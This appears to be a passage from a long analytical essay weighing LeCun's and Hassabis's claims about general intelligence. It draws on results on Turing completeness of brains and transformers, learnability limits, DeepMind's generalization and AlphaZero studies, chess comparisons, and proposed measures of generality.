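The dispute is clearest over cross-validation, a standard way to choose between models by testing them on examples kept out of training. Wolpert compares it with "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the model that did worst on those examples. He can't imagine a scientist preferring this method, but he says the theorems give no reason to reject it without some assumption about the problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that, with enough examples, cross-validation can be expected to choose a model almost as good as the best candidate, while anti-cross-validation can be expected to choose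 one almost as bad as the worst.

Both statements can be true, because in a world without patterns every model would be wrong about half the time on new cases, and the best candidate would be no better than the worst. When some candidates are more accurate than others, cross-validation will usually find a good one, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the old. Wolpert still objects that such guarantees hold the true rule fixed and average over possible data, but a scientist has the data and doesn't know the rule.

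Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is a mistake to look for one assumption about the world that justifies all learning. Many standard algorithms need both data and a model, meaning a set of rules to consider, and people can defend the choice of model case by case. If a learner has good reason to think that only smell affects the taste of oatmeal, then six bad bowls, some smelly and some not, show that the other two are bad too. The reason for choosing a model will depend on earlier experience, and relying on that experience needs its own justification. They accept that this leads back to Hume's problem, but argue that the theorems don't make it any worse.

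They also suggest that the theorems may not apply to everyday human reasoning, because it may not follow a fixed procedure. Hassabis can't easily use this exception, because he describes the brain as an approximate Turing machine. If he is right, a brain, together with the assumptions it starts with, is a learner like any other, and it will fail on some problems that another learner could solve. This supports LeCun's claim that human intelligence is specialized, but only in a sense that applies to every possible machine. The theorems don't show whether the problems people fail on are common in the real world or as contrived as Putnam's sequences.

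## Whether a brain or an AI model can learn anything computable

In his sentence about Turing machines, Hassabis implies that brains and foundation models can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and says that they can learn anything computable from data. A person with enough paper can carry out any computation, and so can some AI systems under certain conditions. The claim about learning is too strong if taken literally, as Putnam's sequences show, but a slightly weaker version is true.

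### A person with paper

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing designed his machine by analysing what such a clerk does. The clerk writes symbols on squared paper, looks at only a few squares at a time and can tell only a limited number of symbols apart. Turing assumed that the clerk also has a limited number of states of mind, and that the current state and the symbols in view determine what the clerk does next. His machine has a tape in place of the paper and a list of rules in place of the states of mind, so it can do any calculation the clerk can. A person can also follow any Turing machine's rules by hand.

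Turing also imagined a clerk who stops after every step and leaves a note explaining how to go on. Anyone who finds the note can continue, so no one person has to remember the whole calculation or live long enough to finish it.

LeCun accepts this, granting in his reply to Hassabis that a properly trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing complete. The person needs the paper because a brain's own memory is finite. Suppose a brain can store N bits and has to repeat a list of N+1 coin tosses after hearing it once. There are 2^(N+1) possible lists, but the brain has only 2^N states, so at least two lists leave it in the same state and it must get one of them wrong. A Turing machine can copy a list of any length, so a brain on its own is not Turing complete.

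Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, later called the approximate Turing completeness of brains "far from an obvious fact". This is compatible with the earlier statement about a trained person with paper, because it is about the brain alone.

### The view that the brain is not a machine

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They say the human brain and mind are "not machines of any kind". They argue that engineers could build human-level intelligence only by emulating the brain in software, but that the brain is a complex system and no known mathematics can predict how such a system will behave. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

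In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) replies that they have shown at most that today's mathematics is inadequate for the task. He says they have no proof that other methods must fail, and a book they cite describes complex systems as "algorithmic". He also rejects the demand for a perfect emulation, because many researchers want a machine that does what the mind does by whatever method, and people themselves drive cars and hold conversations imperfectly. Rapaport agrees that the brain may not be a Turing machine, but cites the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who argues that it computes in a broader sense.

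This dispute has little bearing on whether people can carry out any computation, because someone who follows a list of rules correctly gets the right answer whether or not a program could predict what their neurons are doing. It matters more for learning, because the mathematical limits on what a program can learn apply to people only if a program could in principle reproduce what brains do. Hassabis thinks one could, so he has to accept those limits for brains as well as machines.

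### Transformers and chains of thought

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so for longer calculations it has to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and read them back, as the clerk does on paper.

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers* (Brosamle and Eckstein, 2026) says that most later work builds on a proof by Jorge Pérez and two colleagues. Their transformer could do anything a Turing machine can, but it needed unlimited numerical precision and an unlimited number of steps. In 2024, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal adapted the proof to the kind of transformer that language models use, with some changes to its design. This transformer can solve any problem for which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, provided that its precision grows with the logarithm of that length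 and it can write a long enough chain of thought. Brosamle and Eckstein's construction needs even less precision. The precision grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps adds only a few bits.

Both older proofs also assumed that the model attends only to the positions with the highest scores, but real models use a function called softmax to spread their attention over every position. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) removed this assumption in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*. Softmax makes it hard to keep track of where a Turing machine's head is, so they had the transformer imitate a machine that only counts instead. Their result holds for all inputs if the model also has information about how far apart two tokens are. Without that information, the version they studied can't even recognize palindromes.

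Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that such results depend heavily on how a system manages its context, the text it can read at any one time. Many of the proofs also allow a different transformer for each input length, so a transformer that handles inputs of up to 1,000 symbols may need to be replaced by another for inputs of 2,000. This is an important gap because people use a single model for inputs of all lengths.

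In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked what one fixed transformer can do with inputs of any length. They proved that a common design with finite precision is not Turing complete, even with a chain of thought. For example, every extra term in the sum 1 + 1 + 1 and so on changes the answer. But as the sum gets longer, rounding makes the codes for different positions repeat and turns small attention weights into zero, so the model eventually can't tell sums of different lengths apart.

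Unlimited precision does not fully solve the problem, because changing one symbol early in a long input affects the model's output less as the input grows. In a two-layer model, the upper limit on this effect falls by a factor of 500 when the input grows from a thousand symbols to a million. But a single digit can change the answer to a sum of any length, so the model can't keep favouring the right answer by a fixed margin as sums get longer. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a model that needs no such margin could be Turing complete.

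This doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues, who studied a different design. Their transformer multiplies its attention scores by the logarithm of the input's length, which lets it stay focused on a few tokens in a very long text.

### Models with external memory

An external memory removes much of the difficulty. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a language model connected to one is computationally universal. Qiao and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple agent made of two finite-precision transformers, a memory and a few basic tools. One transformer determines whether to continue, the other computes the next step of a Turing machine, and a tool writes the result to memory. Each transformer handles only one small step at a time. Qiao and colleagues build a separate agent for each Turing machine, but one of those machines is universal, so the agent built for it can run any program.

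They also compared the two approaches on 1,300 arithmetic problems with between 1 and 30 operations. A model working alone had to give its answer in one response. In the agent version, the same model chose an operation, calculated its result and saved the shortened problem, then started again from there. On problems with 30 operations, the agent was ahead by 23 percentage points with Llama3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air. It sometimes did worse on short problems, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

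No test with 30 operations can show whether a system is Turing complete, and these are small models by the standards of 2026. The experiment does show that external memory makes long calculations more reliable, but even with it, GLM4.5-air got only 83% of all the problems right, up from 73% without it. A proof that some transformer could carry out a procedure perfectly doesn't mean that a trained one will.

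### Very simple systems

Turing completeness is also a poor sign of intelligence, because extremely simple systems have it. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky proved that a machine with only two counters can imitate any Turing machine. The two-counter machine works by adding one to a counter, subtracting one, and checking whether a counter is at zero.

The machine packs several numbers into one. For example, it can store 3 and 2 as 2³ × 3² = 72. Doubling 72 gives 144, or 2⁴ × 3², which changes the stored 3 to 4. The machine doubles a number by repeatedly taking one from the first counter and adding two to the second. To store a string of 100 bits, it may have to count to about 2^(2^100), which no physical device could do. In principle, though, the machine can carry out every computation that a person with paper can.

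If carrying out any computation were enough for general intelligence, two counters would have it.

### A sequence that no given program can learn

Putnam used a diagonal argument to prove that any program for predicting sequences fails on some computable sequence. Legg examined the same limit in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), under almost exactly the assumptions in Hassabis's post. A predictor reads the bits of a sequence one at a time and guesses the next. It has unlimited time, memory and data, and it learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell when that has happened. This standard for learning goes back to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on how a learner could identify a language from examples.

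Suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. To defeat it, we always make the next bit the opposite of its guess. It first guesses 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0. That produces a tie, so it guesses 0 and the next bit is 1. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on is easy to continue, but this predictor gets every bit wrong.

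A better predictor might guess that each bit will match the one two places earlier. It would soon learn 1, 0, 1, 0, but reversing each of its guesses produces 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, and it gets all of that wrong. Every computable predictor has an opposite sequence like this, including one that can learn both of these sequences. The opposite sequence is always computable, because a program can run the predictor and reverse each guess.

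Guessing at random doesn't help much. If the predictor tosses a coin to choose its guesses, a program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that bit, so the predictor will be right no more than about half the time.

If brains and foundation models work like Turing machines, each of them has such a sequence too.

### Why trying every program does not work

Even with unlimited time, a learner can't reliably find the right program by trying every one and discarding those that disagree with the data. Some programs run forever without producing another bit, and the learner can't always identify them. It may never make its next guess if it waits for every program's next bit, but it may discard the right program if it gives up on slow ones.

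In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that ignores this difficulty. Like AIXI, it gives shorter programs more weight, and no computer can run it. According to *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024), if a program of N bits generates the data, the predictor will make fewer than N mistakes and then none. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* cites a 2018 finding by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can keep any of the properties that make the predictor optimal.

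### What one learner can still learn

The method does work if the learner considers only programs that are certain to finish, such as those in which the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. The learner lists these programs and predicts with the first one that fits all the data so far. Every mistake rules out at least one program, so the learner eventually reaches a correct one and stays with it.

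Almost any useful program would belong to this group if someone added a generous enough time limit. The sequence that defeats the learner is computable, but not by any program in the group.

A person with endless paper could carry out this method by hand, since it is only another program. Hassabis is therefore nearly right about sequences, because a person who knew the method and had unlimited time, memory and data could learn practically any computable sequence that anyone would want to predict. But so could any Turing-complete system running the method, so this still doesn't give brains a kind of generality that a laptop with unlimited memory would lack. The method would also be hopelessly slow. If the right program were 1,000 bits long, the learner might have to test something like 2^1,000 others first.

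### Powerful predictors must be complex

Legg proved that a simple predictor can't learn even every simple sequence, meaning every sequence that a short program can generate. A program can generate a predictor's opposite sequence by running the predictor and reversing each prediction, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor with a complexity of a million bits therefore fails on some sequence of about the same complexity. To learn every sequence up to a given complexity, a predictor must be about that complex itself.

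Legg also showed that such predictors exist and need to be only slightly more complex than the sequences they predict. His example is a predictor that is given the number of programs up to a chosen length that keep producing output forever. At each step, it runs all the programs up to that length until that many have produced the next bit, and then it can safely ignore the rest. No general method can calculate this number, so somebody would have to supply it.

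Data can't always make up for what a predictor lacks at the start. Legg proved that there are individual sequences that no simple predictor can learn. A predictor that can learn one of them must contain "special information which cannot be learnt just through observing the sequence". Legg adds that beyond a certain complexity, mathematicians can't prove the full power of any particular predictor.

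Legg's theorem is less restrictive than it sounds, because a simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a billion coin tosses followed by endless zeros. The learner that works through a list of programs is also simple, and it learns sequences of unlimited complexity. It can't learn sequences whose programs take extremely long to run, and some of those programs are short. The theorem covers these sequences too, but few people would care if a brain couldn't learn them.

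### Learning from instructions

The diagonal argument assumes that the learner sees only the sequence. A teacher could explain the rule, and a person with paper could then produce as much of the sequence as anyone wanted. If "data" includes instructions, people can learn anything computable. But this is again the ability to carry out any computation, and a laptop can do the same when someone installs a program. Following instructions also doesn't require understanding, and Deutsch's argument about explanations had the same difficulty.

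Worked examples give a learner more than bare data but less than full instructions. A child who sees only pairs of numbers and their products has to work out how to multiply, but one who also sees every line of the working can copy the method. Jiang and colleagues studied an idealized learner that prefers simple transformers and sees the full working for every input up to some length. They proved that, for any yes-or-no question a Turing machine can answer, the learner will settle on a procedure that is correct for inputs of every length, provided the examples are long enough.

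Their result is compatible with the diagonal argument because the learner sees the steps of each calculation, which reveal much more than the answer alone. A complete calculation might take a trillion steps, but each step can be worked out quickly from the ones before it, so the learner never has to guess what happened in between. However, nobody can say in general how long the examples must be, and companies don't train models the way the idealized learner learns. Ordinary training adjusts a network's numbers little by little to reduce its errors, and it may miss a solution that the network could represent.

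### DeepMind's tests on 15 tasks

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind tested what ordinary training finds in practice. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. The training examples were up to 40 symbols long, and the test examples were 41 to 500 symbols long. A network that had memorized typical short examples instead of finding the right procedure would fail on the longer ones.

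The Chomsky hierarchy sorts tasks by the kind of memory they need. The easiest tasks need only a fixed amount of memory. Reversing a string needs a stack, a pile in which only the top item is accessible, and duplicating a string needs a tape that the machine can move along.

The researchers tested five kinds of network: a recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, an RNN with an added stack, an RNN with an added tape, and a transformer. An RNN reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. An LSTM is an RNN that is better at counting. The table gives each network's best accuracy on the longer examples, in percent. Guessing would score 20% on sorting and 50% on the other tasks shown, and the researchers set the pass mark at 90%.

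| Task | RNN | LSTM | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of 1s | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Add binary numbers | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Sort symbols | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |
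| Tasks passed, out of 15 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 2 |

RNNs are Turing complete in theory, given unlimited precision and time, but the plain RNN passed only the four easiest tasks, while the one with a tape passed 11. More training data didn't help the networks that failed, even when they could fit the training examples perfectly. The researchers suspect that the transformer failed on longer inputs because they use position codes that didn't appear in its training.

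These results don't rule out that today's models can duplicate a string, because the transformers tested were small, learned one task each, and had to answer without the chain of thought that the proofs of Turing completeness rely on. The researchers also point out that suitable settings might exist that their training didn't find. But that is the difficulty for Hassabis's argument, since a network may be able to represent a procedure and still not learn it.

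### Training on random programs

If a network's abilities depend on its training data, one way to make it more general is to train it on everything computable. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried a small version of this. They wrote a Turing-complete language with seven instructions, generated random programs in it, and trained networks to predict the programs' output one symbol at a time. They limited each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 symbols of output. Each network saw about 64 million sequences.

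These limits avoid the problem of programs that never finish. They also mean the networks trained on a finite sample from a finite set of tasks, so the experiment can't show that a network could learn *everything* computable. In theory, a perfect learner would approach Solomonoff's ideal predictor as the researchers relaxed the limits.

Larger networks predicted the sequences better, and all of them beat a benchmark based on the length of the program that had produced each sequence. This is a respectable result because the networks never saw the programs, although the researchers call the benchmark loose. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Transformers trained only on sequences from random programs also became slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks from the earlier study.

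A separate test used sequences in which the chance of each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. A practical method makes the best possible predictions for such sequences, and the largest transformer and LSTM matched it after training on them. When the researchers lengthened the sequences from 256 to 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs did better. The transformers had therefore not learned a version of the method that worked at any length.

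Random programs also rarely do anything people care about. One could in principle play chess or print Shakespeare, but the chance of generating such a program is negligible. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that books, code and conversations suit human purposes much better, because people wrote them. A network trained on human writing will probably be more useful than one trained on random programs, but its target distribution will also be much closer to the human one.

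A model trained on human writing can still learn patterns that apply elsewhere. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test in which DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, trained on text, compressed other kinds of data. (A model that predicts data well can be used to store it in less space.) Working on pieces of 2,048 bytes, Chinchilla reduced images to 48% of their original size, compared with 62% for PNG, a standard image format. It reduced audio to 21%, compared with 30% for FLAC, an audio format. A very small transformer trained on text made both kinds of file more than twice as large, so this ability seems to depend on the model's size. The figures leave out the space needed to store Chinchilla itself, which is so large that the model would be useless in practice for compressing a file of this size.

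The same review says that even very large transformers are "not algorithmically universal", partly because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. It predicts that the gap between real models and Solomonoff's ideal will shrink but never close.

### Good averages and rare failures

A model can predict almost as well as the ideal predictor on average and still fail badly in some environments. Li and Teng (2026) calculated how large these failures can be in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose a model falls short of the ideal by only 0.001 bits over a whole sequence, averaged over all environments with simple ones weighted more. In an environment with a complexity of 30 bits, it could still guess at random for roughly a million steps, if we ignore constant factors. The worst possible error doubles with each extra bit of complexity.

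This can happen because some sequences begin in a way that is very rare in training. A model could guess at random after that beginning and predict well everywhere else, with almost no effect on its average performance. In an environment that always begins that way, it would do badly every time. Li and Teng use this to explain how models can get excellent benchmark scores and still fail badly on unusual tasks. Their theorem shows only that such failures are possible, not how common they are in real models.

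It does suggest a remedy. If developers devote a fixed share of the training, say 1%, to a rare family of tasks, the limit on the model's average error on those tasks depends on that share, not on how rare the tasks originally were. But developers have to know which tasks to add, and LeCun argues that people can't imagine the ones they are missing.

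## Whether generality should be judged under limits of time and memory

LeCun's main reply to Hassabis is that practical efficiency matters more than theoretical power. In Benzinga's paraphrase, people are efficient in narrow domains and very inefficient at most other computations. LeCun can therefore call human intelligence specialized even if he accepts that a person with unlimited paper could carry out any computation.

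### The two-layer network

LeCun illustrated the point with neural networks. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the total. In a two-layer network, a layer of hidden units receives the inputs, and an output unit combines their values. Mathematicians proved around 1990 that such a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if it has enough hidden units. LeCun objected that almost every interesting function would need an impractical number of hidden units, so engineers add more layers instead.

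A two-layer network can compute any Boolean function if it has one hidden unit for each input string that should get a yes, with each unit responding only to its own string. But the number of units can get very large. For example, a patternless rule about black-and-white pictures of five by five pixels gives a yes for about half of the 33,554,432 possible pictures. A network built this way would need about 17 million hidden units for that rule, and each extra pixel would double the number.

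Adding layers can greatly reduce the number of units a network needs when the function has the right structure. One example is a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1 and doubles it if it is 1/2 or less, and otherwise subtracts it from 1 and doubles the result. The rule's graph rises in a straight line from 0 to a single peak at 1, then falls in a straight line back to 0. Each time the rule is applied again to its own result, the number of peaks doubles. After 20 applications, the graph is a zigzag of 1,048,576 straight pieces.

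One common kind of unit outputs its total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units can apply the rule once, so a network with 20 hidden layers of two units each, 40 in all, can produce the whole zigzag. In a two-layer network, each hidden unit can add only one bend to the graph, so the same zigzag needs 1,048,575 hidden units. The computer scientist Matus Telgarsky proved in 2015 that shallow networks need exponentially many units even to approximate the zigzag well. With fewer, they get at least a sixth of the answers wrong on tasks built from it.

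Depth also helps in practice. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton write in *Deep Learning for AI* that deep networks often do better on new data than shallow ones with the same number of parameters. They think this is because each layer combines the previous layer's features into more abstract ones.

The analogy is a good answer to Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines, since two systems can have the same power in theory even if one needs a million units and the other 40. But the analogy doesn't show that the brain is the inefficient system. Bengio and colleagues say there is strong evidence that biological perception builds up features in the same layered way, so the brain is closer to the deep network in LeCun's analogy than to the shallow one.

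Extra layers don't help with patternless functions either, because these have no short description however the network arranges its units.

### Chess with a clock

The Decoder reports that LeCun said of human chess, "We suck", and the ratings support him. Carlsen's peak of 2882, in 2014, is the highest official rating any person has reached. Stockfish, a chess program, is rated above 3600 on the main computer lists. If the two scales were the same, Carlsen at his best could expect to score about 1.6 points in 100 games against Stockfish, counting a draw as half a point. The comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings against other programs.

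People also examine far fewer positions. In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found that even grandmasters considered only dozens of positions before a move. Stockfish on a powerful computer can examine about 60 million a second. In three minutes it would examine more than ten billion, about a hundred million times as many as a grandmaster who considered a hundred.

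Whether people are inefficient at chess depends on which resource is measured. They examine far fewer positions per second than computers do, but they play remarkably well given how few they examine.

Chess programs follow one line of play at a time, so LeCun's explanation of how they search isn't quite right. He said people lack the memory for "breadth-first tree exploration", which means examining every possible move at one depth before going deeper. Following one line at a time takes much less memory. Programs also skip lines that can't affect the decision. If one reply already refutes a move, they don't need to examine the others. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side would mean about 2.3 trillion lines. In the best case, skipping lines reduces this to about three million.

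A program can even play chess well without searching ahead. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer to judge moves from the current position alone. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess, where ratings aren't equivalent to official ones. The transformer had 270 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than the brain's 10^14 synapses, so a shortage of memory can't be the whole reason people play worse than machines. But it learned from about 15 billion judgements by Stockfish. Studying them at one per second, without sleeping, would take a person about 475 years.

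Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that writing a program that plays much better than he does is "not particularly difficult" with modern computers. Such a program doesn't need much hardware either. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

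Stockfish plays better chess than Carlsen, but whether a player is "good" depends on the standard. Losing to a better player doesn't make Carlsen bad at chess, just as Stockfish wouldn't become bad at it if someone wrote a stronger program. One result, weak or strong, also isn't enough to judge how narrow or broad an intelligence is.

Hassabis replies that people invented chess, which shifts the question from how well people play to what they can create. People also wrote chess programs such as Stockfish. LeCun can still say that people are bad at chess, since creating the game and its programs doesn't improve Carlsen's moves. But Hassabis's reply gives a reason not to judge the range of human intelligence by how well people perform under time limits.

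### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Hassabis helped to develop, has a learning method that is much more general than any of the players it produces. The method starts with the rules of a game and a network that chooses moves almost at random. The program plays against itself, using the network to guide a search through possible moves. It then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favored and the winner of each game. The improved network guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

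DeepMind used this method for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and trained a separate network for each. It published these results in 2018.

| Game | Training time | Games against itself | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | Won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | 140 million | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games |

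The network that plays chess can't play Go, so LeCun's word "specialized" fits it as well as it fits Deep Blue. Hassabis's word "general" fits the method that produced the network, since that method can learn at least three games. In his December post, Hassabis says that the *architecture* of a general system can learn anything computable.

Even the method is general only across games with exact rules, two players who take turns, and a board that both can see. Goldfeder and colleagues cite this work when they write that newer "general" methods still succeed by exploiting structure shared by a family of tasks. DeepMind's later system MuZero didn't need to be told how its moves would change the game and could also learn Atari video games, though it too trained separately on each game.

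Human generality looks more impressive than AlphaZero's in one respect. A person can keep adding specialties without losing old ones, although each new one still takes time. Carlsen can take up Go and keep his chess, and he also speaks several languages, whereas DeepMind had to train a new network for every game.

### Counting experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task can't by itself show intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires skills.

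Chollet's formula divides how far a system had to go beyond its training examples by the sum of its relevant built-in knowledge and its experience. Suppose two systems reach the same level at a task whose difficulty, in this sense, is 0.6. One had built-in knowledge of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/0.3 = 2. The other had the same built-in knowledge but experience of 1.1, so it scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. Chollet averages these scores over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the more valuable ones. The exact quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's measure, they are uncomputable and vary with the programming language.

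Chollet's definition conflicts with Hassabis's definition of general intelligence. Hassabis allows a system as much data as it needs, but Chollet says unlimited data can hide a lack of intelligence. The learner that works through a list of programs would nearly count as general by Hassabis's standard, but it would score very low on Chollet's formula if it needed a vast amount of data.

AlphaZero also does badly by this standard. Someone who played 20 games of chess a day for 20 years would play about 146,000, and AlphaZero's chess network trained on 300 times as many. Bengio and colleagues, including LeCun, write that systems learning only from rewards need a very large number of interactions, whereas people can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. They attribute people's faster learning to background knowledge picked up by observation "in a task-independent manner", which is a broader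 description of human learning than LeCun usually gives.

Chollet's basic formula doesn't fully support LeCun either. It limits experience but leaves out calculation time and energy, which Chollet discusses separately. A system that learned chess from ten games and then spent a century computing would still score highly, even though it could never finish a game in time.

Chollet also explains why people once found chess a convincing sign of intelligence. "No one is born knowing chess," he writes, so a good player must have learned it with abilities that would also serve for many other skills. A chess program may have no such abilities, because its programmers did the learning, and Chollet distinguishes their intelligence from the program itself. This supports Hassabis's reply about invention, since a machine's victory over Carlsen doesn't show that the machine is better than Carlsen at learning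 new things.

LeCun and Hassabis lean towards different views that both have a long history in psychology. According to one, evolution assembled the mind from special-purpose mechanisms. According to the other, the mind starts as a blank slate that experience can turn to almost any purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues are close to the first when they call human intelligence "a collection of specialized capabilities". Hassabis is closer to the second, though he doesn't say brains start out blank. Chollet thinks both views are probably wrong, which fits his position that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

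### Separating breadth from ability

In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues published a metric that separates how general an agent is from how capable it is. They arrange tasks by difficulty and plot how often the agent succeeds at each level. Its capability is the area under this curve. Its generality is high if it succeeds at nearly everything up to some level and fails at nearly everything beyond, and low if its successes and failures are mixed across many levels.

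Suppose there are five levels of difficulty with ten tasks in each. One agent solves every task in the two easiest levels and nothing else. Another solves four tasks in each level. Both solve 20 of the 50 tasks, so they are equally capable, but the first is much more general. The researchers applied the metric to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that a very specialized agent can be highly capable and a general one can have little capability.

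This undermines LeCun's use of chess. Beating Stockfish is extremely difficult, so people's failure to do it shows limited capability, not limited generality. To show narrowness, he would need evidence that people fail at easy tasks while succeeding at harder ones.

He can do that if difficulty means the amount of computation a task takes. Almost everyone can walk across a crowded room, but few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, even though the multiplication takes much less computation, only 100 single-digit products and some additions. This kind of contrast is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, and both LeCun and the February paper cite it as evidence that human generality is an illusion. LeCun says computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots in 2025 still couldn't do what any cat can.

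If difficulty is instead measured by how many people fail at a task, the same evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Mental multiplication counts as hard and walking as easy, so people look general because they succeed at the easy tasks and fail at the hard ones. This is close to the circular reasoning that LeCun complains about. He and Hassabis argue over "extremely" and "some degree" without a shared scale. The metric provides one, but people's place on it depends on how researchers measure difficulty.

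Psychologists use "general intelligence" in yet another sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a common factor called *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, stresses that the term describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. Researchers have found these correlations repeatedly, so LeCun's statement that the concept "makes absolutely no sense" is too sweeping.

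A single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on such tests. Krakauer made the same calculation for 19 language models on five benchmarks and got 90%. On a set of four benchmarks, the share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models specialized in reasoning. The drop could indicate growing specialization, but the 64% comes from only four models. The high figures are also partly due to progress over time, because newer models tend to do better on everything.

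Spearman's factor can't show whether the human range is wide, because a test that everyone fails has no effect on *g*.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing generality as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). They distinguish two reasons for calling people general. One is that an educated adult can do many kinds of thing, such as planning, moving around and abstract thinking. The other is that human intelligence can specialize in medicine, plumbing, chess or any other task. They think both reasons are circular, because people choose the tasks and then find that people can do them. They admit that the ability to specialize is close to what they want from AI, but they object to calling it general because people adapt well only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address".

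That phrase is hard to reconcile with their own examples of medicine and advanced mathematics. They could say that people manage these by reusing abilities that evolved for other purposes, but then the range of tasks is much wider than the phrase suggests and includes Hassabis's example of the 747.

They reply that Hassabis's point about Turing machines misses the issue. Even if brains are approximately Turing complete, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". To support this, they repeat LeCun's count of functions, which applies to every finite machine.

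The results they cite about planning are better evidence. A planning problem specifies a starting position, a goal and the actions allowed, and in the worst case such problems quickly become intractable. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, illustrates how this can happen. Its rules fit in a few lines, but the shortest solution for 30 discs has more than a billion moves. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect a planner for every kind of environment to be fast, whereas one built for a restricted family can use whatever structure its problems share. This is a real disadvantage of generality under limits, and unlike the count, it involves tasks that someone could state, but it applies to machines as much as to people.

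#### The three criteria

Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition must describe something feasible, be internally consistent, and allow researchers to measure progress. They reject seven definitions of AGI or intelligence, giving one reason for each. They call Hassabis's 2024 definition inconsistent because it covers only what humans can do and leaves out physical tasks. OpenAI's wording is on the list twice. They reject it as inconsistent where they credit it to other researchers, and as impossible to assess where they credit it to OpenAI.

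They define SAI as intelligence capable of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and of adapting to tasks outside the human range "that have utility". They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, and it doesn't have to be able to do all these tasks already.

The definition of SAI has some trouble with the paper's own criteria. Nothing can exceed humans at noughts and crosses, because people can already play it perfectly. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" would fix this. The paper's abstract and formal definition also set very different requirements. The abstract says SAI must exceed humans at anything *important* that they can do, whereas the formal definition covers any task they can do.

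The measure is the weakest part of Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal. They reject OpenAI's definition because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks, but showing that a system can adapt to any human task would take the same set. Speed can also be measured in several ways. AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours, far faster than any person, but it used about 5,000 specialized chips to generate its practice games. One chip would have needed about five years. By number of games played, AlphaZero learned much more slowly than a person.

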